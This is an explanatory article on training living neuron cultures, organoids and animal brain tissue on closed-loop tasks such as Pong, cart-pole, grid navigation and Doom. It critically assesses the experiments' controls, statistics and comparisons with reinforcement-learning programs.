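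DeMarse and colleagues connected a rat culture on 60 electrodes to a simulated animal. The culture's activity moved the animal through a virtual world, and the animal's sensory input returned to the culture as patterns of pulses in less than a tenth of a second. The animal had no task to improve at, but in 2005 DeMarse and Dockendorf gave a rat culture one by connecting it to a flight simulator. Errors in the plane's pitch and roll determined the stimulation, and the culture's responses set the controls. The researchers treated those responses as adjustable weights and tuned them with bursts of high-frequency stimulation until the plane flew straight and level. The culture in effect supplied two or so adjustable parts of an autopilot, which the computer adjusted electrically. News reports overstated this when they described a brain in a dish that flew a jet.

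Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech then automated the search for good training pulses. Chao and two colleagues published two studies in 2008 that are easy to confuse. In one, they used no living cells but simulated 1,000 simple neurons with 50,000 synapses and 60 virtual electrodes. The excitatory synapses followed a timing-based plasticity rule, with no reward signal. The network steered a simulated animal that was supposed to move to the middle of a circular field and stay there.

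Every five seconds, a short sequence of pulses signalled which quarter of the field the animal was in, and the network's response moved it. If it moved outwards, the program picked a training pattern from a pool of 660, one for each combination of 60 choices for the second electrode and 11 choices of timing. If movement improved after a pattern, the program added a copy of that pattern to the pool, which raised its chance of selection from 1 in 660 to 2 in 661. If movement got worse, the program removed a copy. When the animal was moving inwards, the network received only weak random pulses, to keep its synapses stable.

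The simulated animal learned the task, and relearned it after the researchers changed its sensory signals. It failed without varied training patterns or without selection based on performance. Since the simulated neurons had only ordinary plasticity, the experiment showed that plasticity and a search algorithm can be enough for goal-directed behaviour. It did not test whether real neurons have the right kind of plasticity.

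Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008), in *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, tried a similar algorithm on living cortical cultures. Within tens of minutes, the cultures reached activity states that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the most informative control, which later studies have rarely matched, the researchers recorded a sequence of training pulses that had worked and replayed it to the same culture regardless of what the culture was doing. The replay produced neither significant plasticity nor the desired behaviour. Since the pulses were the same, the amount of stimulation cannot explain the original improvement, which required pulses that depended on the culture's current performance.

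### DishBrain and Pong

The DishBrain experiment made the field famous. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected flat cultures from Cortical Labs to a simplified, single-paddle version of the video game Pong. Pulses in one region of the chip signalled where the ball was, and the balance of activity between other regions moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a brief, regular burst at many electrodes after a hit, and four seconds of random stimulation after a miss, before the game restarted. The Dresden group later used the same kind of feedback in its digit experiment.

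The analysis covered 399 sessions. Nine cultures of mouse cortical cells played 101 of them and eleven cultures of human cortical cells played 138. The other 160 were controls of three kinds. In 80 sessions the chip held nutrient liquid but no cells. In 42 "rest" sessions, active cultures moved the paddle without receiving any information about the game. In 38, computer-generated random noise moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues measured rally length, the number of hits before a miss, and compared the first five minutes with the last fifteen.

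Only the human and mouse cultures that played the full game improved significantly, and in the later period both outperformed every control. The human cultures started worse than the mouse cultures, the cell-free chips and the random paddle. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the human cultures may have been exploring or controlling the paddle badly. Some of their improvement was therefore recovery from a poor start. The mouse cultures did not have this poor start, so their result is easier to interpret.

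The gain was statistically clear but small in practical terms. Even in the later period, a typical rally lasted only a hit or two before the culture missed. A person watching one game would have had trouble telling a trained culture from a random paddle, and it took hundreds of sessions to establish the difference. Those sessions also came from only twenty cultures, so they are not hundreds of independent tests. (The paper's title added to its fame by claiming "sentience", a word that other neuroscientists disputed.)

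DishBrain is better evidence that feedback changed the play than for any particular theory of why. Kagan and colleagues also tried replacing the random stimulation with silence, and letting the game continue without any response to a miss. Neither worked as well. That fits the free-energy account, under which silence after a miss gives the culture nothing unpredictable to avoid. But it also fits a simpler explanation, stimulation avoidance, in which a network drifts away from states where it receives a lot of stimulation. A miss brought four seconds of pulses and a hit brought a tenth of a second, so such a network would improve whether or not the pulses were predictable. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to give the same number of pulses at the same strength after hits and misses, and vary only their order.

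*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which a hydrogel, a soft, water-filled polymer with no cells, also improved at Pong after researchers wired it into the game. The distribution of ions in such a gel can retain a trace of past currents, which can affect its later responses. DishBrain's cell-free chips did not improve, so the gel result does not account for the improvement seen with neurons. But a rising score in a closed loop is weak evidence of learning in the sense that interests neuroscientists, because a material with no synapses can also produce one.

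### Whether organoids have the machinery

DishBrain used flat cultures. It makes sense to check whether an organoid's synapses can change in the ways memory requires before asking whether it can learn a task. The Johns Hopkins group behind organoid intelligence checked this in human neural organoids, in peer-reviewed work from 2025.

The researchers looked at immediate early genes, which neurons switch on soon after strong activity and which help to make synaptic changes last. The organoids expressed several of these genes, and drugs that altered neural activity also changed this expression. The organoids also had receptors involved in strengthening synapses. One, the NMDA receptor, opens fully only when the cells on both sides of a synapse are active at about the same time, so it can detect that one cell helped to make another spike. The researchers also delivered theta-burst stimulation,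 short clusters of pulses that neuroscientists commonly use to strengthen synapses in brain slices. Afterwards, some of the organoids' responses changed briefly and others changed for longer.

The group called these the "building blocks" of learning and memory, which is about right. Without both the receptors and the plasticity, there would have been little point in trying to train organoids. But the organoids had no task and received no feedback that depended on their behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether anyone can direct the plasticity towards a goal.

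### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tried to do that with organoids grown from mouse embryonic stem cells. They reported the experiments in a 2024 preprint, since published in *Cell Reports*. The task was "cart-pole", a standard exercise in control engineering. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling, much as one balances a ruler on a hand. This is a harder test than a single correct response, because the pole falls soon after the controller stops correcting.

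The researchers first recorded spontaneous activity to find neurons that gave clear signals, then stimulated each one fifty times and noted which others spiked within a few milliseconds. From these responses, they chose two input sites, two output sites and a separate pool of sites for training pulses. They preferred inputs that directly and reliably affected the outputs.

During the task, the pole's angle set the rate of pulses at the two inputs. With the pole upright, each input received about one pulse a second. As the pole approached its limit of 16 degrees, one input received nearly nine a second and the other slightly less than one. The computer counted spikes at the two outputs, smoothed the counts over time, and pushed the cart in proportion to the difference between them. An attempt ended when the pole passed its limit. Each cycle of attempts lasted fifteen minutes and was followed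 by forty-five minutes of rest.

Training pulses came only between attempts, and only if the average time over the last five attempts had fallen below the average over the last twenty. There were three conditions. In one, the organoid never received training pulses. In the "random" condition, it received a 0.3-second burst through five randomly chosen training sites. In the "adaptive" condition, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose two sites, using a running estimate of how useful each had been:

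V(new) = V + 0.3 × (R − V) × E

R is the number of seconds the organoid balanced the pole on its latest attempt. E measures how recently the algorithm used the site. It rises by 1 when the algorithm selects the site and shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value after each further attempt. If a site has a value of 10 and the organoid balances the pole for 20 seconds after pulses there, the site's value rises to 13. If the next attempt also lasts 20 seconds but the algorithm doesn't use that site again, E is 0.3 and the value rises only to about 13.6. The algorithm then selects sites with a probability proportional to their values. Robbins compares the algorithm to a coach who says "you're doing it wrong, tweak it a little bit in this way".

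To judge the results, the researchers simulated controllers that pushed the cart at random and used the top 1% of the best controller's performance to set a threshold of 20.5 seconds. A cycle counted as proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted longer than that.

| Training | Cycles | Proficient cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random | 68 | 4.4% |
| Adaptive, alternating with other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
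| Adaptive, continuous | 141 | 45.4% |

The figures in news coverage are correct but easy to misread. UC Santa Cruz reports a "winning" rate of 46% with adaptive training and 4.5% with random training, and ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem* gives 46% and 4.4%. These are percentages of fifteen-minute cycles, not of individual attempts to keep the pole up. A cycle could count as a win when only about a tenth of its attempts were good.

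The two headline numbers also come from different kinds of experiment. The random cycles alternated with other conditions, while the 46% comes from separate runs in which organoids received only adaptive training. The fair comparison is between 22.8% for adaptive training (21 of 92 cycles) and 4.4% for random training (3 of 68). That difference is still large, about fivefold instead of tenfold. The University of California's licensing page for the method, *Organoid Training System and Methods*, lists the two adaptive figures separately, as over 45% and 23%.

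The preprint reports 16 organoids in 38 experiments, with 432 cycles in total. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids* (Robbins, 2025), the data release for the published paper, lists the same number of cycles but 19 organoids. One experiment could include up to 75 cycles, and an organoid that did well in one cycle tended to do well in others over the following hours. The statistical tests treated each cycle as an independent observation, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the very small p-values imply.

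According to UC Santa Cruz, performance was back at its starting level after the 45-minute rest. The gain may have disappeared much sooner, since 45 minutes was just the length of the break. David Haussler, one of the senior researchers, thinks organoids with several brain regions may be necessary for lasting learning. But Bakkum and colleagues reported longer effects in flat cultures, where plasticity stayed above its baseline for 80 minutes after two hours of training. Forgetting within 45 minutes may therefore not be a general limit on neurons in a dish.

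This forgetting makes the 45.4% harder to explain. If an organoid starts each cycle from its baseline, hours of earlier training should not help it, yet continuous training did about twice as well as alternating training. One possible reason is that the algorithm kept its table of values between cycles, and a longer run gave it more time to find effective pulses. The organoids might also have been in slow states that happened to favour the task, or the researchers might have used better organoids for the long runs. They ran only adaptive training continuously, so the data cannot show which explanation is right.

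### Other explanations for an improvement

**Electrical artefact.** A stimulation pulse is far larger than a spike, and the voltage it leaves behind can look like neural activity. If the decoder picked up that voltage, the computer would partly be responding to its own pulses. DishBrain's cell-free chips are a good control because they had the same electronics and never improved. Robbins and colleagues subtracted the artefacts with software, kept the training sites separate from the inputs and outputs, and sent no training pulses while the pole was up. Their trained and untrained cycles had the same input pulses, so an artefact from those pulses could raise every score but is unlikely to explain the difference between conditions.

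**Fatigue.** Repeated stimulation can weaken a culture's responses, and weaker responses may suit some tasks better. For example, a controller that pushes the cart too hard would balance the pole longer if its output sites became less active. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, a July 2026 preprint, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues measured how large this weakening can be. They gave two human organoids ten pulses on each of days 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. A third organoid of the same age received its first stimulation on day 7.

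On day 7, the third organoid, the control, responded at 93% of the array's 4,096 electrodes. The other two responded at about 10%, although on earlier days they had at times responded almost everywhere. Their response to the day's first pulse was still strong, but their responses collapsed over the following pulses. All three organoids were the same age, so age cannot explain the difference. But with only one control, chance differences between organoids might explain part of it. The pulses were also very strong, at a nominal 100 microamperes through 26 or more electrodes at once. Most learning experiments use much weaker currents at a few sites, so their cultures probably tire less.

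Fatigue is an unlikely explanation for Shahaf and Marom's result, in which the target response became more frequent. It does not fit the cart-pole comparison well either. Each random burst used five sites and each adaptive burst only two, so if tiring the organoid had improved its performance, random training should have worked at least as well. The gain disappeared after a rest, but this doesn't count against fatigue, which also wears off with rest. DishBrain is more exposed to this objection. Its control groups included chips without cells and cultures that received no game signals, but no culture received the stimulation from another culture's game. Such a "yoked" control would get identical pulses at times unrelated to its own play. If it improved as well, the improvement would be due to the stimulation itself rather than to learning from feedback.

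Cultures change from hour to hour without any training. The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one likely reason. Neurons in a dish receive far less input than neurons in a brain, and they adjust their own excitability to match. Connecting a culture to a game increases its input, so its activity may shift regardless of the score. A simple comparison of activity before and after the game cannot distinguish this shift from learning.

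One solution is to measure the drift first. *Random Neuronal Networks show homeostatic regulation of global activity*, a 2018 study of flat cultures, monitored each network for four hours before and four hours after a half-hour of training. The long baseline shows how much a network changes without training. The study found that overall activity returned to its usual level after training, while changes in particular pathways persisted. DishBrain's rest sessions served a similar purpose, although they removed the game's input along with the feedback. Robbins and colleagues alternated conditions in the same organoid, so a slow rise or fall would affect every condition, provided that adaptive training did not always come last.

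Researchers discard preparations that do not work, and with enough attempts some cultures will perform well by luck. Robbins and colleagues chose the neurons by hand, and if an organoid never balanced the pole for more than ten seconds in its first cycle, they picked different input and output sites. The strength of the direct connections, measured before training, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the best performance of each experiment, so a good part of the difference in skill existed before training began. Selection therefore limits what we can infer about organoids in general from the absolute scores, but it does not explain why adaptive training beat random training, as long as both used the same organoids and sites.

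In the cart-pole study, a reinforcement-learning program improved alongside the organoid, but it did not do all the learning. The program never moved the cart or altered the decoder, and it could affect the score only by delivering pulses between attempts. Its choices would have made no difference if those pulses had left the organoid unchanged, so the organoid evidently changed, at least for some minutes.

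But in the cart-pole experiment, the program directed the training by recording what had worked and deciding what to try next, and it kept that record when the organoid returned to its baseline. In DishBrain, a fixed rule determined the feedback, so any learning had to take place in the culture. The claim for the neurons is therefore stronger in DishBrain, though the effect is much smaller. The organoid and the program together produced the larger effect in the cart-pole experiment.

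Even the part of the advantage attributed to the program needs another control. Random and adaptive training differed in how many sites the computer stimulated as well as in how it chose them. The five-site bursts used in random training may disturb an organoid more than the two-site bursts used in adaptive training, so gentler stimulation could explain some of the advantage. Stimulating randomly chosen pairs of sites would show whether it does. Replaying one organoid's successful pulses regardless of its current performance, as Bakkum and colleagues did in 2008, would test whether the feedback itself mattered.

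## Do living neurons outperform artificial networks at anything?

Researchers claim that a dish of neurons improves at Pong faster than a program given the same number of tries, though nobody claims that it plays well. They call this sample efficiency, meaning how much performance a learner gains from a given number of examples or interactions. A sample-efficient learner can still play badly. If one player goes from one hit per rally to two in twenty minutes, and another makes no progress for a day but then never misses again, the weaker player was more sample-efficient over those twenty minutes.

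In two studies, both with Cortical Labs researchers among the authors, cultures beat standard programs in this sense. Neither study shows a culture beating a simple program suited to such a short game, and in one study a program like that did about as well as the human neurons.

### Pong in seventy rallies

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared neuron cultures playing Pong on the DishBrain system with three reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The preprint led to a 2025 paper in *Cyborg and Bionic Systems*.

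The best known of the three programs is the deep Q-network, or DQN. It uses an artificial neural network to estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. After a move, it compares its estimate for that move with

reward + 0.95 × (best estimate for the next situation)

and changes its weights slightly to narrow the gap. Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards one move at a time, and a DQN usually needs a great many games. The other two programs, A2C and PPO, directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how much a single update can change.

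The researchers used 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells, each 20 minutes long. A culture played about 69 rallies in that time, so each program got 70. They trained every program 150 times from different random starting weights, to stand in for 150 different cultures.

Over the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture had significantly longer rallies than all three programs, and only the cultures' rallies had become significantly longer since the first five minutes. However, one of the programs, A2C, significantly increased its share of rallies with at least three hits with two of the three types of input. The human cultures had the largest percentage improvement, but this measure favours groups that start badly, as the human cultures did.

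All three programs reached high scores when the researchers let them play 11,000 rallies. The comparison covers only 70 rallies, early in training, when deep reinforcement learning is weakest. Khajehnejad and colleagues are open about this, since they were studying learning from small samples. They searched for good settings for each program, and larger training batches or extra layers did not change the outcome.

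### What the programs could see

The inputs are a bigger problem. A culture received the ball's position through eight electrodes. The choice of electrode depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate signalled the ball's horizontal distance. The choice of electrode therefore indicated whether the paddle had to go up or down, which is the most important information in Pong.

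The programs played with three different inputs. One was an image of 40 by 40 pixels, made by subtracting the previous frame from the current one. The researchers worried that so many pixels might slow learning, so they also tried two much smaller inputs. According to the preprint's methods, one of these contained only the changes since the previous frame in the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the paddle's top and bottom edges. If the ball and the paddle both rise by one pixel, that input is the same whether the ball is level with the paddle or twenty pixels above it.

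The other small input gave the ball's distance and which of eight horizontal strips of the court it was in, but nothing about the paddle. The programs had no memory of their past moves, from which they might have worked out where the paddle was.

If this description is accurate, the two inputs meant to make the comparison fairer left out information that the cultures had. The image input kept more of it, because a moving ball shows up in the difference between two frames, and the programs came closest to the cultures with that input. The failure of the programs with small inputs is therefore poor evidence about sample efficiency, since a program that cannot tell where the ball is relative to the paddle will not improve much even with far more than 70 rallies.

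The preprint's supplement contains a better opponent. It is a small program based on the same free-energy theory that inspired DishBrain's feedback. It divides the game into 37 × 8 × 8 = 2,368 situations, according to the ball's two coordinates and the paddle's height, and stores a preference for each of three actions in each situation. A number called risk, Γ, starts at 0.55 and falls as the program succeeds. The program changes its preferences for recent moves in proportion to

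1 − 2Γ

When the risk is 0.55, this value is −0.1, so the moves just made become slightly less likely. When the risk is 0.2, the value is +0.6, and those moves become much more likely.

This program did as well as the human cell cultures when it remembered its last seven moves, and better on some measures, but it did worse than them when it remembered only three. Khajehnejad and colleagues call the result preliminary and reasonably present it as a reason to study biologically inspired algorithms. But the program is ordinary software that stores a table of 7,104 numbers, so its performance leaves little evidence that living cells have a special advantage at Pong.

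### 1,296 ways to stimulate a culture

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in their May 2026 preprint from Cortical Labs and Honda. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* reports that the researchers will present it this year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Cultures steered an agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. At each step it could move forward, turn left or turn right. A sensor gave one of three readings for where the smell of food was strongest: left, straight ahead, or right or behind. The agent gained 2 points for reaching the food and lost 0.2 for hitting a wall. For any other step, its score was the change in the strength of the smell.

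The culture received orderly bursts of pulses after a positive reward and random pulses otherwise. The strength of the smell depends only on distance, so turning on the spot, even in the right direction, would bring no reward and would trigger the same random pulses as a mistake. This may be why the researchers found that the cultures improved mainly in their use of the forward move.

The study mainly aimed to find out how best to stimulate a culture. The researchers varied the lowest and highest pulse rates, the strength and length of each pulse, and two aspects of the timing, which gave 1,296 combinations. They screened these on 16 cultures in trials of 30 steps, then tested the 64 most promising on ten more cultures. Five of the ten played 150 steps in a row, and the other five played five episodes of 30 steps with two-minute rests. This left twelve settings. The search took about 4,000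 hours of interaction with the 26 cultures.

With the best settings, cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in the single long episode and 1.25 times as much in the five short ones. They scored 3.6 and 5.6 times as much as a baseline that fed recorded spontaneous activity into the decoder. The researchers also measured "agreement", the share of steps on which the culture's action matched the sensor. With three actions, chance is 0.33. The table gives agreement in the five short episodes.

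| Runs | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Top 1%, decoder scrambled | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Among the top 1%, agreement rose from 0.39 to 0.53, but all of that rise came in the last episode. Among the top 10%, the rise was about half as large.

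### Could luck produce the rise?

The top 1% of settings will look good by chance even if no culture learns anything, just as the luckiest ten of a thousand coin tossers will have impressive records. Chance could also make performance under those settings appear to improve, depending on how the researchers picked them.

If every culture only guessed, agreement over one 30-step episode would average 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the researchers ranked single runs by the last episode, the top 1% would average about 0.56 in that episode and 0.33 in the earlier ones, a larger rise than they reported. If they ranked runs by the total over all five episodes, the top 1% would average about 0.44 in every episode, with no rise. If they ranked settings by the last episode but averaged five cultures per setting, chance would raise the last-episode average only to about 0.44.

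The preprint defines performance as the total score and mostly pools several cultures for each setting, so its settings were probably selected in a way that cannot easily produce a jump to 0.53. But according to its abstract, the twelve final settings "consistently demonstrated learning across multiple episodes", and choosing them for that reason would mean selecting for the rise itself. Activity in real cultures also drifts and repeats, which makes lucky streaks longer than these calculations assume.

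In the controls without cells, agreement stayed around 0.1, so the electronics were not solving the task by themselves. But these controls don't show whether the result with cells was luck, because a chip with agreement far below chance isn't guessing at random. It probably registers so few spikes that it keeps choosing the same action.

For the scrambled control, the researchers took the top recordings and decoded them again with the three actions assigned to the wrong regions of the chip. A lucky recording would fail this test just as a skilled one would, since luck under the correct assignment doesn't carry over to the others. In fact the averaged result could not have come out any other way. There are six ways to assign three actions to three regions, and on any given step exactly two of them produce the matching action. The six agreement scores therefore always add up to 2, and the average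 of the five wrong ones must be

(2 − agreement with the correct assignment) / 5

For the last episode, this gives (2 − 0.528) / 5 = 0.294, which matches the published figure. The scrambled line in the table is the top line in another form.

In one of the five wrong assignments, the researchers swapped only left and right, and agreement still rose from 0.33 to 0.41. A culture that simply moved forward more often, during a period when the food happened to be ahead more often, would produce the same rise under this assignment and the correct one. Agreement reached 0.53 under the correct assignment, so the turns probably contained some information too.

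The best evidence against luck is that settings found on one set of cultures also worked on others. The baseline with recorded activity is also evidence, provided that the researchers selected its best runs in the same way. Some cultures probably did adapt to the task, but the top 1% overstates how much. The researchers could get a clearer answer by running the twelve settings on new cultures and reporting every run.

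### A fair silicon opponent

Zhou and colleagues tried about 9,500 configurations of their DQN, far more than they tried on the cultures. The network was very small, with eight hidden units, and learned from each experience only once. When it was given up to 1,000 episodes, 200 times the original number, it levelled off at about 75% of the maximum score. It needed at least 20 episodes to match what the cultures had reached after five.

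The researchers had the DQN learn from each experience only once to put it in the same position as the cultures. But this removes the feature that helps a DQN make the most of limited data. A DQN normally stores its past moves and trains on them repeatedly, and the one in the Pong study stored up to 10,000. A program can recall its past moves perfectly using few computing resources, and anyone choosing between a program and a culture for a real task would make use of that.

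The navigation task is also so small that it hardly needs a neural network. The sensor has three values and there are three actions, so a lookup table with nine entries can hold everything a player without memory could learn. Suppose that all nine entries start at zero and that each update moves an entry halfway towards its target. The agent happens to move forward with the food ahead, and the smell gets stronger by 0.2. The entry for "ahead, forward" becomes 0.1. Later the food is to the left and the agent happens to turn left, which earns nothing but puts the food ahead. With the same discount of 0.95 as in the Pong study, the entry for "left, turn left" becomes

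0.5 × (0 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.0475

After two fortunate moves, the table now favours the right action in both situations. In 150 steps each entry would come up about 17 times on average, so such a table would probably learn most of the rule within an episode or two. A programmer could also write the rule in three lines, which would remove the need for training.

Zhou and colleagues left out tables and hand-written rules because they considered them "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial networks. That is a good reason if the aim is to find a program that learns in a similar way to a culture, but not if it is to find out whether the culture is efficient. A nine-entry table that learned faster would show that the task was easy and that the DQN was a poor choice for it.

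A fair test of whether tissue is worth using compares it with the cheapest program that can do the same job with the same information, rewards and number of steps. The program should be allowed to reuse its data. In the Bristol Braille study, such a comparison almost erased the organoids' advantage. Khajehnejad and colleagues also mention model-based programs, which learn to predict the game and can then practise in their own simulation, but leave that comparison for future work.

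The 150 steps do not include the 4,000 hours that the researchers spent finding out how to stimulate the cultures. They also leave out most of the DQN's training, since 9,500 configurations at 150 steps each come to more than 1.4 million steps. For both sides, therefore, the figure does not cover everything needed to learn the task from nothing. If a new task requires a new search of this size, most of the practical advantage of learning in 150 steps disappears.

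A culture also takes much longer per step. With the best settings, it had two or four seconds to respond and then received feedback for twice as long, so 150 steps took between 15 and 30 minutes. A DQN of this size could play thousands of simulated episodes in that time. Sample efficiency matters less in a simulated grid, where samples are easy to generate, than when a robot may break or a patient has to sit through every trial. IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy* reports that the same collaboration also connected the system to a physical robot dog, where sample efficiency would matter more.

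### Fifteen units working together

In October 2026 Cortical Labs announced HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1 units. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a deep Q-network (DQN) scored about 32% on a task that involved guiding a virtual character, while the best single unit scored 40% and groups of units scored about 70% to 80%. On a symbol-recognition test, accuracy rose from 80% with one unit to 99% with seven. These are preliminary results from the company.

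The symbol result is close to what ordinary voting would give. Suppose that seven classifiers are each right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that there are two possible symbols. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are:

35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³ + 21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ = 0.967

Voting therefore reaches 96.7% without any cooperation between the units. More symbols help because they split the wrong votes between several answers. If there are four symbols, errors are spread evenly and ties are broken at random, the most popular answer is right about 99.1% of the time.

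A rise to 99% would suggest that the units' errors were fairly independent, because voting would help much less if they made mostly the same mistakes. That would help an engineer build a reliable machine from unreliable cultures. But seven mediocre programs with independent errors would gain just as much from voting. To claim a "hive mind", the company would have to show that linked units do better than the same units voting separately.

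The navigation scores are harder to interpret because the percentage may be a share of the maximum score rather than of correct moves, and small improvements at each step can add up over a route. The best single unit scored 40% against the DQN's 32%, a ratio of 1.25, which is the same as in the May preprint. The larger lead comes from comparing a group of cultures with one DQN, when a fair comparison would use a group of DQNs. If HIVE's scores are on the preprint's scale, the groups did about as well as a single DQN does after long training.

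### What the neurons did in Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of a CL1 playing Doom, a three-dimensional shooter from 1993. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that Sean Cole, an independent developer with little experience of biological computing, built the system in about a week. The system played better than one that fired at random, but it often lost. Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs told AFP that the neurons began like "a beginner who's never played a video game before" and later targeted enemies more often (Geo News, *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'*, 2026).

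The published code of the project, DOOM Neuron, shows what each part does. An encoder, a conventional neural network, takes in the game's state and a reduced image of the screen. For each group of electrodes, it sets a pulse rate between 4 and 40 per second and a current between 1 and 2.5 microamperes. The CL1 counts the spikes the culture produces in response. A linear decoder, like those in reservoir computing, then scores each of 54 combined actions, such as moving left while shooting. Actions with higher scores are more likely to be selected.

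PPO, one of the programs that the cultures beat at Pong, trains both the encoder and the decoder. Killing an enemy adds 200 points and taking damage subtracts 10. After 2,048 steps, PPO goes over the stored record four times and makes the choices that preceded good results more likely. It cannot calculate how a change in a pulse will affect the neurons, so it treats the stimulation as a choice, like an action in the game.

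This design makes it hard to attribute the learning to the cells. Suppose that pulses at one group of electrodes reliably cause spikes there, as they would in almost any healthy culture. The encoder can learn to stimulate that group whenever a demon is on the left, and the decoder can learn that spikes there mean "turn left". The system then plays better even though the neurons have only relayed a signal and learned nothing. The encoder has ample capacity for this, with about 370,000 adjustable weights in its image-processing layers alone, while the DQN in the navigation study had a few dozen.

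Cole wrote tests for this problem into the code. One replaces the spike counts with zeros, and another replaces them with random numbers. The developers report that the system learned nothing in either test, and argue that the neurons must be doing the learning. But the decoder has no constant term, so when all the counts are zero, all 54 actions score zero and the system picks among them at random, whatever the encoder does. Random counts contain no information about the game. Both tests therefore cut the connection between the encoder and the decoder. Like the shuffled spikes in reservoir experiments, they show that the signal passes through the neurons, but not that the neurons improve it.

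The developers also say that rewards kept rising after they froze the encoder, one of the two trained networks. This is stronger evidence because further learning by the encoder can't explain the later improvement. But the decoder could explain it if it was still learning.

Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the decoder itself learns to play the game. The warning applies to an optional version of the decoder with a hidden layer, and the developers say they used the simple version for the video. The simple decoder is less able to do this, but the encoder can still learn most of the game. Buntz is right that nobody has yet shown that the neurons can "carry the policy instead of just riding along".

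Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* nevertheless quotes Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs describing the demonstration as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning". According to Popular Science, the company says that the system reached its level of play faster than silicon-based machine learning. The most informative test of that claim would compare the system with a version of Cole's software that sends the encoder's output straight to the decoder, without the culture. If that version learned faster, the culture would be slowing the system down. To find out whether the cells learn anything, the researchers could freeze the encoder and decoder and run a yoked control, in which some cultures receive another culture's feedback. Both this demonstration and DishBrain lacked that control.

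## What has been done with animal brains and brain tissue?

The neurons that played Doom had a trained program on either side of them, and a flat culture has no wiring suited to any task. Instead of growing new circuits, some researchers have connected their electronics to nervous systems that developed inside animals and already have useful wiring. This wiring lets a fish keep its balance and a cockroach climb over rubble without an engineer adjusting any synapses.

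Tissue from an animal also has a natural route from input to output, as *Connecting Neurons to a Mobile Robot* points out about the lamprey experiment described below. An anatomist can tell the engineer where signals enter and leave the tissue, whereas Zhou and colleagues had to search for a long time to find the best way to stimulate their cultures. The drawback is that the circuit evolved to do a particular job, which may not be one that anybody wants a computer to do.

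### A lamprey's balance circuit steers a robot

Lampreys are eel-like fish with large neurons that biologists have mapped well. Neurons in the brainstem receive signals from the balance organs and send commands down the spinal cord to keep the animal upright as it swims. Around 2000, Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi's group at Northwestern University removed brains from anaesthetised larvae and kept them in cold, oxygenated salt solution. A robot's light sensors replaced the balance organs, and its two wheels the muscles. Sanguineti (2000), in *Connecting Brains to Robots*, reported that the combination behaved stably, and that responses to light varied between brains but were systematic.

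Karniel, Kositsky and colleagues (2005) describe the set-up in *Computational analysis in vitro*. The robot started in the middle of a circular arena about 60 centimetres across, with lights around the edge. The more light reached its left sensors, the faster an electrode on the left of the brainstem delivered pulses, and a second electrode did the same on the right. Two more electrodes, one on each side, recorded spikes, and software converted each side's firing rate into the speed of one wheel.

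The robot usually drove towards the light, because most of the excitatory connections it used cross from one side of the brainstem to the other. The simplest model of the tissue has four weights. With u for the pulse rates and y for the wheel speeds on the left (L) and right (R), it is

y_L = w_LL u_L + w_LR u_R

y_R = w_RL u_L + w_RR u_R

Suppose both crossed weights, w_LR and w_RL, are 1 and the other two are 0. A light on the right might produce pulse rates of 10 on the right and 4 on the left. The left wheel turns at speed 10 and the right wheel at 4, so the robot turns right, towards the light. If the uncrossed weights are larger, it turns away from the light. In *New perspectives on the dialogue between brains and machines*, Mussa-Ivaldi, Alford and colleagues (2010) took this idea from Valentino Braitenberg, who described imaginary vehicles with such wiring in a 1984 book.

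In early trials with more than 40 brains, driving towards the light was the most common response, according to Perkins in *Lamprey cyborg sees the light and responds*. In the 2005 study, if a robot first moved away from the light, the researchers swapped the connections to its wheels, because it would soon have had little light to respond to. They also adjusted the two outputs until equal stimulation gave equal wheel speeds. The light-seeking was therefore partly their own design. But the signal did pass through living neurons, since the interface produced no response when they put the recording electrodes in salt solution or dead tissue.

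Karniel and colleagues also asked how much the brainstem was computing. They fitted ten models to recordings from 31 brains and tested each model on data that they had held back. The best simple model gave each side a short memory of its own output:

y_L(n) = w_LL u_L(n − 1) + w_LR u_R(n − 1) + v_LL y_L(n − 1)

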